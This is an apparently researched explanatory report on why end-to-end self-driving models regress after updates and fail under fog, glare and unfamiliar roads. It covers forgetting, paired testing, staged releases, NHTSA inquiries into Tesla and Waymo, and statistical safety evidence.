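The same thing happens in large models. If training takes a small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the loss $L$ on scene $x$, the planned braking $B$ in another scene $z$ changes by approximately

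$$\Delta B(z) \approx -\eta\, \nabla_\theta B(z)^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta L(x)$$

This is zero only if the two gradients are perpendicular, which roughly means that the model's behavior in the two scenes depends on the weights in unrelated ways. For most pairs of scenes, the effect of one step is probably tiny. But retraining takes thousands of steps, and engineers can compute the effect only for scenes they thought to include.

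Modular systems don't fully contain a change either. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of testing methods for robots, notes that traditional regression testing assumes the effects of a change stay local, which isn't true of autonomous systems. For example, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846*, a communication fault between two chips in Tesla vehicles in October 2021 made the neural networks on one chip process video less consistently. The networks then output negative speeds for other vehicles, which could set off false collision warnings and emergency braking.

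### Forgetting after fine-tuning

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier skills when a model trains on something new. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured it in nine driving models built on vision-language models. Each model had to name the important objects in 1,000 images of rare scenes. The driving models' scores were between 30% and 74% of those of the foundation models they came from. In one scene, a driving model missed kerbs and rocks that its foundation model had recognised.

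These scores depend on what a model writes, so a driving model that has learned to give shorter answers would lose points even if it still detected the rocks. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a popular precaution in which developers freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones, also made little difference. Mao and colleagues found that a model with 3 billion parameters retained 64.6% with LoRA and 64.3% when they retrained all the weights. Freezing the original weights doesn't preserve the original behaviour if the added weights affect every output.

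Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. *MindDrive* (2025) describes a driving VLA that did best after two rounds of training in simulation. With further rounds, its success rate fell from 55.1% to 45.1%, which the researchers attribute to forgetting. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that continued reinforcement learning lowered NAVSIM scores by between 3.1 and 7.3 points out of 100.

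Liu's group tried to limit where a fix applies, as a software patch does. They trained added weights on the hardest 1% of cases and used them only when a scene resembled those cases, with the original planner handling the rest. This raised the NAVSIM score from 87.0 to 91.6. But the system relies on a statistical estimate of similarity, and at the best setting the original planner handled only about half of scenes, so the fix still affected a great deal of ordinary driving.

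The more common remedy is *replay*, which mixes old training data with the new. *RoG-DAgger* (2026), a method for correcting end-to-end driving models, uses one old example for every three new ones. The need for replay may also depend on how well the model was pretrained. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that strong pretraining and a small amount of replay may be enough to limit forgetting in VLAs that control robots.

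Replay might not have prevented the braking at dusk, because the old data may have contained few empty streets at that hour. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with paired scenes. In one, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle inserted into a reconstructed real street. The other is a control scene with the same parked vehicle and no pedestrian.

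Leaving the control scenes out of training raised the share of plans that avoided the pedestrian from 75.1% to 94.4%, but the model's progress score in the control scenes fell from 0.669 to 0.224 (higher is better). The model had learned to brake near parked vehicles whether or not anyone was there. A test suite with only pedestrian scenes would have favoured this version.

### Counting repairs and new faults

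To find new faults, engineers have to compare the old and new versions of a model scene by scene, because the change in pass rate shows only the difference between the number of scenes fixed and the number broken. Suppose the old version passes 9,500 of 10,000 test scenes and the new one passes 9,550. The new version could have fixed 100 scenes and broken 50, or fixed 400 and broken 350.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the term *negative flip* for a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. It calculates the rate by dividing negative flips by the total number of cases, so in 10,000 cases, 50 new faults give a rate of 0.5% and 350 give 3.5%. Some later work divides by the old version's successes instead, so published rates are directly comparable only if they use the same denominator.

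*McNemar's test* estimates whether the improvement could be luck. It ignores every scene where the versions agree. If they were equally good, each remaining scene would be as likely to be a repair as a new fault, like a coin toss. With $r$ repairs and $n$ new faults, the test computes

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(r-n)^2}{r+n}$$

A result above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time by chance.

| Repairs | New faults | Scenes that changed | McNemar's test |
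|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 150 | 2,500 / 150 = 16.7 |
| 400 | 350 | 750 | 2,500 / 750 = 3.3 |

With 100 repairs and 50 new faults, the engineers can be fairly confident that the new version passes more scenes of this kind, because a lead of 50 heads over tails is very unlikely in 150 coin tosses. With 400 repairs and 350 new faults, they can't be as confident, because the same lead is not so unusual in 750 tosses, but they can still examine the 350 new faults.

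Neither figure shows whether the new faults are the dangerous ones. The 100 repairs might be jerky stops and the 50 new faults collisions with pedestrians, and the test would still give 16.7. Engineers therefore have to sort the new faults by severity and examine the worst individually. The test also assumes the scenes are independent. If 40 of the new faults come from one drive through a tunnel, they are closer to one fault than to 40.

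The model can also introduce chance. If its paths depend on random starting values, as Alpamayo's do, a single run of each scene can miss a new fault that appears in only some runs. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) studied this in reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with 16 attempts at each problem. When the researchers retested problems that a model had previously solved on every attempt, about 21% of the retests produced both right and wrong answers. Overall accuracy levelled off after about 100 training steps, but losses of previously solved problems kept rising. In driving, it would be a serious regression if a scene went from 20 safe runs out of 20 to 15, and a single run would miss it three times out of four.

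### What paired tests of driving models have found

The most detailed results come from *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026). It updated two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, on seven groups of real driving scenes in sequence, and compared each updated planner with its starting version, which stood in for the one already on the road. Both planners receive a list of objects instead of camera images, so the study covers only planning.

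In the main comparison, the original PlanTF passed 32 of 56 scenes in closed-loop simulation. Across 12 series of updates, which differed in training method, order and random seed, the final versions lost 146 passes (38% of the original successes) and gained 56 (19% of the original failures). No final version of either planner was measurably better than the one it would have replaced. A test of 56 scenes could easily miss a small improvement, but all eight versions tested on a larger set of 630 scenes scored below the original.

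Average results hid most of this turnover. In the main series, a single PlanTF update changed the result on 26% to 29% of the scenes outside the group it was training on, while the overall pass rate fell by 0.6 to 6 percentage points. In another comparison, PlanTF lost 116 passes and gained 117 between just after it learned a group and the end of the series, so its pass rate barely changed.

Some of the turnover is unrelated to the new data. When Li and colleagues repeated the same updates with a different random seed, the two resulting versions disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenes. Even 4 scenes is 7%, about the same rate as the 750 changed scenes in 10,000 above. Before attributing a regression to a new recording, engineers should measure how many scenes change when they alter only the seed.

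Open-loop tests were a poor guide to which versions to release. Six of the 12 updated PlanTF versions had a better average displacement error (ADE) than the original, but all six drove worse in the simulator. The mismatch was more alarming when Luo and colleagues trained AutoVLA in open loop. The share of its plans that avoided the pedestrian rose from 26% to 58%, but in simulated driving it hit the pedestrian in 75% of runs, up from 36%. Closed-loop training then cut the collision rate to 12%.

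One update can do a lot of harm, as it did to Diffusion Planner. The original planner passed 48 of the 56 scenes. After seven updates with small added networks and no protection against forgetting, it failed 28 of those 48 scenes and passed 2 that it had failed before. Most of the losses came from the update on the last group of scenes, labelled "stationary". When training also replayed 512 stored scenes from each earlier group, the planner lost one pass and gained two. Removing the part of each weight change likely to disturb earlier groups, which in effect makes the gradients more nearly perpendicular, worked about as well.

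Both methods failed when the "stationary" group came first, because they protected only what the planner had learned during the updates. The researchers kept no data from the planner's original training, and a developer that starts from another company's model may not have that data either.

### Choosing which scenes to rerun

Companies can keep a suite of test scenes, add each failure they repair, and run every new version of the model through it. One copy of a failed scene isn't enough, because a model might pass it but fail when a van in it is a different colour. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) turns one failure into a family of variations that are supposed to preserve its root cause. After an update, engineers rerun the family to see whether the fault persists, weakens or disappears. This works best when they know the root cause, which they often don't for an end-to-end model.

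A fixed test suite contains only situations that somebody has thought of. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) instead searches for scenes where an update has made behaviour better or worse. It uses rules such as "if visibility drops, the car should slow down", and looks for changes in weather or traffic that make one version break the rule more than the other. Engineers need to know only which way the behaviour should change, not the ideal path for each scene.

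Checking a fix would take fewer tests if we could predict which old successes it might break and test only those. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tried this for language models and found no signal that worked across updates. There is little reason to expect this to be easier for driving models.

The test software needs version control too. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers corrected a fault in the program that fed videos to V-JEPA 2, a model that learns from video. The model and videos stayed the same, but 41 of 2,024 verdicts changed, while overall accuracy moved by only 0.2 percentage points. A developer that updates its simulator and driving model in the same week should run the old model in the new simulator before deciding that the new model has regressed.

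### Penalising new mistakes during training

Developers can also discourage regressions while the new version trains. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises the usual methods. One is *distillation*, in which the new model learns partly by reproducing the old model's outputs. Applied to driving, a simple version would be

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda \sum_{s \in P} D\big(\tau_{\text{old}}(s),\, \tau_{\text{new}}(s)\big)$$

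Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the ordinary loss on the new data, $P$ is a set of scenes that the old version passed, $D$ is the distance between the two versions' trajectories, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalises a change.

Some researchers go further and require the rate of negative flips to be zero or below a fixed limit. In practice they turn that requirement into a penalty like this one, which doesn't guarantee that the new version will meet the limit. The penalty also preserves successes that came from a shortcut. If the old version stopped at red lights only because the car in front did, training would reward the new version for driving the same way and might make the shortcut harder to remove.

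Another approach is to run both the original and the fixed versions and choose between their outputs for each input. A car would need more onboard computing and a reliable way to choose between two trajectories in a fraction of a second.

### Silent running and staged release

A new version can first run beside the old one without controlling the car, which is often called *shadow mode*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as one step in a typical release. The developer starts with stored scenes and simulator stress tests, then runs the new version in shadow mode, then lets it control a small part of the fleet. The developer releases it to the whole fleet only after testing the monitoring and the means of restoring the old version.

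Silent running exposes a model to conditions that nobody selected in advance. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested the method on software upgrades for robots and other embodied agents. In each run of the experiment, silent running caught 17 cases of drift from the agent's operating policy that isolated tests had missed, along with 8 cases of unstable retrying.

But silent running is a form of open-loop testing, so the copycat problem can distort its results too. If the old version brakes for the pedestrian at the kerb and the silent one plans to drive on, the engineers see the disagreement without endangering anyone. A moment later, though, a silent version that copies the car's last action will also plan to brake, so it could agree with the old version almost all the time without being able to drive by itself.

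In a staged release, the new version first controls a small number of cars. Tesla's faulty 2021 update, version 10.3, went to drivers with early access to FSD. According to FenderBender's *Tesla Recalls 12K Units Over Software Error*, Tesla uninstalled it after reports of unwanted emergency braking, then released version 10.3.1. The recall covered 11,704 cars. The staged release limited how many people were exposed to the fault, but customers were the ones who discovered it.

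A small release is much less likely to reveal a rare fault. If a fault occurs once in a million miles on average, 100,000 miles of driving has about a 10% chance of revealing it. Safety recalls also pressure developers to release fixes quickly, because the version on the road has a known defect. Waymo began installing its construction-zone remedy on June 16, 2026, and according to NHTSA, every vehicle capable of driverless operation had it by June 29.

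### A regression with a start date

Waymo's school-bus recall appears to document a regression. The defect report that NHTSA published covers software "beginning with the 8/20/2025 driverless software release" and before the November 5 release. The first event in its chronology came 33 days after the August release, on September 22, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo identified the event by monitoring its cars on the road.

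The start date suggests that an earlier version handled school buses correctly and the August release broke that behaviour. This isn't proof, because the report gives no results for the earlier version in the same situations. Waymo may well have run a paired test, which would settle the question, but outsiders can see only the dates.

### Unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas

In February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars that slowed suddenly for no visible reason. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. The agency announced on July 2, 2026 that it had closed the inquiry (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

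The unexpected braking in Tesla's cars may itself have been a regression. In its closing summary, NHTSA (2026) notes that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's move from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Tesla released two firmware updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the braking. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The agency closed its inquiry because of this decline and the low hazard, having identified no collisions, but added that this was not a finding that no defect exists.

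Those firmware updates predate FSD's switch to an end-to-end model in 2024. The inquiry also covered Autopilot and ordinary adaptive cruise control. Its outcome is therefore not evidence that Tesla can fix an end-to-end model without breaking something else.

It is also weak evidence that the 2022 updates worked. Of the 1,182 complaints the agency lists, it had 314 when it opened the inquiry and 67 date from 2024 onwards, so about 800 arrived between February 2022 and the end of 2023. The summary doesn't give dates within that period, so complaints may have fallen soon after the updates or stayed high for another year. NHTSA observed that complaints also rose and fell with news coverage, including coverage of the inquiry. Owners may have grown used to the problem and stopped reporting it, and Tesla changed its software many times in those four years.

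The simplest way to stop a car from braking at shadows is to require stronger evidence before it brakes, but this could make it brake later for a pedestrian in poor light. Uber made a similar trade-off before the crash in Tempe, when it suppressed hard braking to avoid false alarms. A count of unexpected braking also can't detect late braking, the most worrying side effect of such a fix, so engineers would have to run the old and new firmware on the same two sets of scenes, one with harmless shadows and one with real obstacles, and count the changes in braking in each.

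## Why do weather, light and road layout produce failures that are hard to predict and explain?

A driving model that nobody has updated can still start to fail when the weather turns or its developer sends it to another city. The cause is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions a model trained on and those it meets. A good average score gives little warning of this, because common conditions dominate the average. Suppose a model plans a dangerous path in 1 of 1,000 clear scenes and 1 of 20 foggy ones. If 1% of scenes are foggy, the overall rate is

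$$0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.05 \approx 0.0015$$

In a city where 20% of scenes are foggy, the same model has a rate of 0.0108, about seven times as high.

Fog and dust remove information from the camera image, and glare distorts it. An unfamiliar junction leaves the image clear but can change which action is right. In each case the model can fail without any sign of uncertainty, though for different reasons.

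### Fog and the empty street

In the kerb scene, thick fog could reduce the image to what looks like an empty street. The model has to plan a path anyway, and most streets that looked empty in its training recordings really were empty. Suppose someone is about to cross in 1 of 100 such scenes, and the image-processing layers miss 1% of pedestrians in clear weather but 60% in fog. If they have detected nobody, the probability that someone is there after all is

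$$\text{clear: } \frac{0.01 \times 0.01}{0.01 \times 0.01 + 0.99} \approx \frac{1}{10{,}000} \qquad \text{fog: } \frac{0.01 \times 0.6}{0.01 \times 0.6 + 0.99} \approx \frac{1}{166}$$

When the road looks empty, the danger is 60 times as great in fog as in clear weather. A model trained almost entirely in clear weather has learned the clear-weather risk, so it would drive on at full speed. To slow down, it would have to detect the fog and also have learned that a road that looks empty is less likely to be empty in fog.

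Priyadershi and Frtunikj corrupted the camera images for Alpamayo-R1 in 1,996 recorded scenes. They simulated haze (visibility of about 500 metres) and dense fog (about 100 metres), darkened and brightened the images, and added random noise at four strengths. The table includes only the weakest and strongest noise. Path error is the average displacement error (ADE) from the human driver's path.

| Images | Path error | Stated reasoning changed | Path deviated by more than "5 m" |
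|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.00 m | – | – |
| Haze | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Dense fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Darkened | 2.06 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Brightened | 2.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Faint noise | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Severe noise | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

Dense fog barely increased the path error, but this is only limited reassurance because the whole path was still in view. Visibility was 100 metres, and at 10 metres per second Alpamayo's path is only 64 metres long.

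The last column is easy to misread. Priyadershi and Frtunikj measure the deviation between the clean path and the corrupted one as

$$D = \sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_{64}^2}$$

where $d_t$ is the distance between the two paths at point $t$. A steady gap of 0.625 metres therefore gives a deviation of 5 metres. Their comment that such deviations are enough to carry a car across several lanes at highway speed doesn't follow from this formula.

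Their main finding is that the deviation averaged 21.8 metres when the stated reasoning also changed and 4.1 metres when it stayed the same, a ratio of 5.3. Spread evenly along the path, these are gaps of about 2.7 and 0.5 metres. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link correlational, since the reasoning and the path could both depend on the same damaged visual information, so the finding does not establish that fog worsens the path by worsening the reasoning.

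Random sampling may also contribute to the ratio. They reset the random seed before every run, but Alpamayo draws random numbers first to choose its words and then to start its path. Depending on how the software draws them, a sentence of a different length could give the path a different random start, which would change the path even if the fog had no effect on it. Fixing the path's starting numbers separately would show how much of the ratio this explains.

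Alpamayo's texts were worded as confidently for corrupted images as for clean ones, so their tone didn't indicate a problem. Under severe noise, one text changed from keeping a distance to the vehicle ahead to keeping the lane "since no critical agent needs attention." A change in the text was a better warning. Across all eight corruptions, the text changed for 64.7% of the paths that deviated by more than 5 metres and for 10.2% of those that didn't. However, detecting a change requires a clean copy of the same image, which a car in fog doesn't have.

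### Glare and false evidence

Bright light can create misleading evidence, which may leave a model more confident than missing evidence would. For example, low sun shining into a traffic signal can make an unlit green lamp look lit. An image-processing network that relies on the lamp's colour and position could then mistake the signal for green. A shadow across the road can similarly look like an obstacle.

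Glare also erases differences in brightness between objects. An ordinary camera image stores brightness from 0 to 255. If a grey coat has a brightness of 180 and the wall behind it 200, making the scene 1.6 times as bright would give 288 and 320. Both exceed the limit, so the image stores 255 for each and the coat can't be distinguished from the wall. Darkening the scene to 0.4 times its original brightness would give 72 and 80, which are closer together but still distinct.

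Darkening the images changed more of Alpamayo's texts and paths than brightening them did. Perhaps brightening had less effect because few important objects were bright enough to wash out. Brightening a whole image is also a milder test than low sun, which tends to wash out part of the image completely, often the part that shows the road ahead.

In the dark images, 39% of the texts changed but the path error rose by only 0.05 metres, which could be due to chance. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that the car's recent motion kept the path close to where it would have been. That works only in an open-loop test, where the recent motion comes from the human driver.

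They also report that the scenes Alpamayo handled best were the most fragile. When following another vehicle, its path error was lowest on clean images, at 1.75 metres, but rose by as much as 0.34 metres under corruption. The evidence for this is thin, because severe noise raised the error by almost as much, 0.30 metres, across all scenes.

Cleaning up the images first did not help much. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tried six standard filters, and the best lowered the average deviation from about 22 metres by 0.7 metres, a reduction that was not statistically significant. The filters appeared to reduce very large deviations and increase small ones. But unusually large deviations tend to shrink on a second run and unusually small ones tend to grow, so some of this pattern would probably have appeared even if the filters had no effect.

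### Answering without an image

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 vision-language models with clean images, with no image, and with images corrupted in 15 ways, including by rain, snow, fog, water on the lens and lost frames. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 20,498 questions on 19,200 frames, about what objects are doing, what they will do next and how the car should respond.

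Without an image, the models often gave plausible, detailed answers and scored about as well as with clean images. They could sometimes identify damaged images when asked directly, but didn't mention the damage otherwise.

Part of this result comes from the questions. In the dataset Xie and colleagues started from, "Going Straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own next movement, so a model could get most of them right by always giving that answer. They rebalanced the answers for DriveBench, but the questions still contained clues. Many identify an object by its camera and position in the frame, and they found that OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes judged an object's movement from its position even when it had the image.

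These models predate 2025 and are far less capable than today's, and they were answering questions rather than planning paths. But the result fits He and colleagues' finding that a driving model did almost as well in open-loop tests without images. When a model scores nearly as well on a test without images, passing that test in fog is no evidence that it can drive in fog.

### A clear view of an unfamiliar road

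Most of the United States allows drivers to turn right at a red light after stopping, but New York City prohibits it unless a sign permits the turn. A model trained elsewhere could detect every car and pedestrian at a Manhattan junction in perfect weather and still turn right illegally on red.

Imitation learning teaches a model to estimate $p(a \mid x)$, the probability that a human driver takes action $a$ given the sensor input $x$. Fog mainly changes which inputs the model receives, whereas a new city can change $p(a \mid x)$ itself. If 95% of drivers in the training recordings turned after stopping, the model can be 95% confident in turning even where that is wrong in the new city. A detector of unfamiliar input may miss the error because the image looks ordinary.

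The size of the effect varies with the planner and the pair of cities. *RoCA* (2025) tested end-to-end planners trained in one city and moved to another. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) summarises those results, saying that path error and collisions both rose substantially without adaptation. It adds that Wayve's large models can transfer without new recordings to cities close enough to the training data, but still need new recordings for cities with distinctly different traffic.

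Performance drops more for some planners than for others, even without a change of city. A shortcut such as continuing the present motion fails when the road requires something else. *RoCA* also gives results for a targeted part of the nuScenes recordings, where every planner had a higher path error than on the full set. The collision rate of AD-MLP, which plans from the car's own motion without cameras, rose from 0.28% to 1.40%. For PARA-Drive+, which also uses cameras, it rose only from 0.19% to 0.24%.

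*Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) gives a closed-loop example. The part of the system that controls the car was trained in a single simulated town, although the image-processing part was trained in all of them. In two other towns, the car completed 84% and 94% of its routes but lost about three quarters of the credit to penalties for collisions and traffic violations. On longer routes, it completed 85.4% but scored 2.96 out of 100, mainly because it hit vehicles and ran red lights.

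The unfamiliar layout can't be the whole explanation. An older system called LMDrive, whose vision and language parts had trained in every town, scored lower than the new system in both towns. On the long routes, LMDrive scored 5.98, about twice the new system's score, by covering only 12.7% of the distance and standing still much of the time.

### Do pretrained vision encoders help?

A *vision encoder* is the part of a model that turns pixels into lists of numbers for the later parts to use. Encoders pretrained on broad collections of images are trained on far more kinds of weather, light and street than any set of driving recordings contains. Further training on driving may erode this advantage. Mao and colleagues found a similar loss in driving models, which lost some of their foundation models' ability to recognise objects.

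Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FROST-Drive*, avoided the problem by freezing the encoder of InternVL3, a general vision-language model, and training only the parts that come after it. They tested the planner on Waymo recordings selected for rare situations. The score gives full marks to any path close to one that human raters preferred. At 11 metres per second or more, "close" means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways after three seconds. A path that misses by twice the allowed distance gets a tenth of the marks:

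$$\text{score} = r \times 0.1^{\,\Delta - 1} \quad \text{when } \Delta > 1$$

where $r$ is the full mark and $\Delta$ is the error divided by the allowed distance. Unlike ADE, this treats a metre towards oncoming traffic as much worse than a metre of late braking.

The planner with the frozen encoder clearly beat one whose encoder Dong and colleagues had retrained on driving, and it finished in the top three of Waymo's challenge. But freezing alone is not enough, since a frozen encoder pretrained only on ImageNet, an older collection of labelled photographs, did worse than the retrained one. The more successful frozen encoder came from a model with 72 billion parameters and produced longer lists of numbers, which Dong and colleagues found to improve performance independently. The result is therefore good evidence for using a strong pretrained encoder, but weaker evidence for freezing it.

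*TerraTransfer++* (2026), from the driving-software company Applied Intuition, also uses a frozen pretrained encoder. It scored 59.4 on NAVSIM's hard scenes, ahead of the previous best of 57.1. But its planner learned from simulated self-play instead of recordings of human driving, so the encoder may have contributed little to the improvement.

A cleaner test would compare two planners that use the same encoder, frozen in one and retrained in the other, in weather and cities missing from the driving data. Even a perfect encoder would help mainly with fog and glare. Recognising the red light in Manhattan might not change whether the planner turned.

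### Counting the combinations

If engineers can't predict which conditions a model will fail in, they can try to test them all. A modest list might have 10 kinds of weather, 6 kinds of light, 50 road layouts and 20 traffic situations, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. That makes

$$10 \times 6 \times 50 \times 20 = 60{,}000$$

combinations. If the model's paths depend on random starting values and each scene needs 20 runs, the total is 1.2 million.

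Software testers often settle for covering every *pair* of conditions, because many bugs depend on only one or two conditions. Each of the 50 layouts has to appear with each of the 20 traffic situations, which takes at least 1,000 scenes. Choosing the weather and light in those scenes carefully can cover all the other pairs too.

| What the tests cover | Fewest scenes |
|---|---|
| Every single condition | 50 |
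| Every pair | 1,000 |
| Every group of three | 10,000 |
| Every combination | 60,000 |

Testing pairs is enough only if no failure needs three conditions at once, and some plainly could. For example, a wet road reflects glare into the camera only when the sun is low and the street runs towards it. There are 3,000 combinations of weather, light and layout, so the chance that the 1,000 scenes include a particular one is about one in three at best. If the failure also needs a pedestrian at the kerb, the chance falls to 1 in 60.

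With hand-written code, engineers can sometimes rule out failures that occur only when weather, light and road layout combine in a particular way. If a braking rule uses only an object's distance and speed, they know the layout cannot alter the rule, and they can test the rule and the detector separately. An end-to-end model computes the car's path from all its inputs together, and engineers cannot tell from its weights which conditions interact. A model that passes a thousand tests may have no such failures, or it may have hundreds.

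The list simplifies the real conditions. "Fog" can mean visibility of 500 metres or of 30, and the sun's angle changes by the minute. Each added yes-or-no condition, such as whether the lens is dirty, doubles the number of combinations.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

No developer can test everything, so Tesla relies on the driver to handle what FSD can't. The driver needs to know when the cameras have become unreliable. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect this and alert the driver. NHTSA calls this software a degradation detection system and has been investigating it for two years.

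NHTSA opened the inquiry on October 17, 2024, after reports of four crashes. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) covered 2,410,002 vehicles and broadly described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The opening document for that analysis, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. It describes the alleged defect as a failure to detect that the cameras' view has deteriorated and to warn the driver appropriately.

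In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further similar crashes, in which NHTSA says FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In these crashes, the driving software failed to detect the vehicle and the software meant to detect glare or dust failed too, and both depend on the same cameras.

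The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla filed its report on June 27, 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently, so there may be more. The agency is examining six other recent incidents. People outside Tesla can't calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes without knowing how many miles FSD drove in such conditions.

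The crashes are also poor evidence about end-to-end models specifically. The fatal one happened before FSD version 12, and the four that prompted the inquiry happened by October 2024, when Tesla had only just finished switching to them.

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. It also asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust Tesla used to train the detection software, how often that software raised false alarms or missed real problems, and what threshold triggers an alert. Another request asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

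The agency also asks about changes Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility. It wants Tesla's counts of false alarms and misses for each change, along with any trade-offs Tesla observed.

Most of the answers may never become public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one of Tesla's earlier responses has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla seeks similar protection for data on eight incidents. NHTSA can still use this material, but the public faces both withheld information and an opaque model.

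Tesla says FSD needs an attentive driver who intervenes when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. In a 2025 email to the company, Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's defects office, noted that the owner's manuals also tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and asked how Tesla reconciled this with its public statements. The July letter quotes several of them. Elon Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post about its trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight, and Tesla wrote that it can drive in "whiteout conditions".

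Tesla told investors in April 2025 that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare. When the first phase of the inquiry closed eleven months later, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed its update to the detection system or in which vehicles. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), a Chinese motoring article labelled as AI-generated, reports that Musk argues against radar because sensors that disagree create more risk than a single kind of sensor. Disagreements between sensors do need to be resolved, but in the crashes under investigation, a radar that still detected the vehicle ahead would have been useful because it disagreed with the cameras.

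Tesla was due to answer most of the requests by August 12, 2026. NHTSA extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us", false braking and the details of each crash (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The inquiry was still open in early December, with no recall. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) explains that the agency must complete an engineering analysis before it can seek one. 试驾备忘录 reports that FSD version 15, released in November, adjusts the car's speed control for bad weather. If the agency seeks a recall, it will have to establish whether a defect found in older software is still present in the new version.

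## What safety guarantees can be given for a model that cannot be read?

No developer can test every combination of weather, light and road, so a safety guarantee has to extend from the situations engineers have checked to those they haven't. There are three main ways to do this for an opaque model. A *statistical* guarantee comes from counting failures and depends on future driving resembling the driving already observed. A *formal* guarantee is a mathematical proof about the network's behavior on every input in a defined set, but it helps only if that set includes what the cameras will record. An *architectural* guarantee comes from a simpler system that can overrule the network's dangerous plans, and depends on that system being able to detect the danger.

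### Miles without a death

Suppose a car has the same small probability $p$ of causing a death in every mile it drives. The probability that it drives $n$ miles without one is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

The chance of a clean run of $n$ miles, $e^{-pn}$, falls to 5% when $pn = \ln 20 \approx 3$, or $p \approx 3/n$. If the true rate were higher than $3/n$, a clean run would have been less than 5% likely. After such a run, statisticians therefore say they are 95% confident that the rate is below $3/n$.

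*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this reasoning to the American death rate for human drivers, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing that a self-driving system matches that rate takes $3 / (1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the best case, because a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles, and even then a car that really is 20% safer has only a 50% chance of passing the test. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without a reported injury are enough to show that a car matches the human rate of reported injuries.

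### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, by coincidence almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure. The company compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same cities:

| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
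| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. That is a reduction of about 82%, too large to be due to chance. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive. It also raises the human rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

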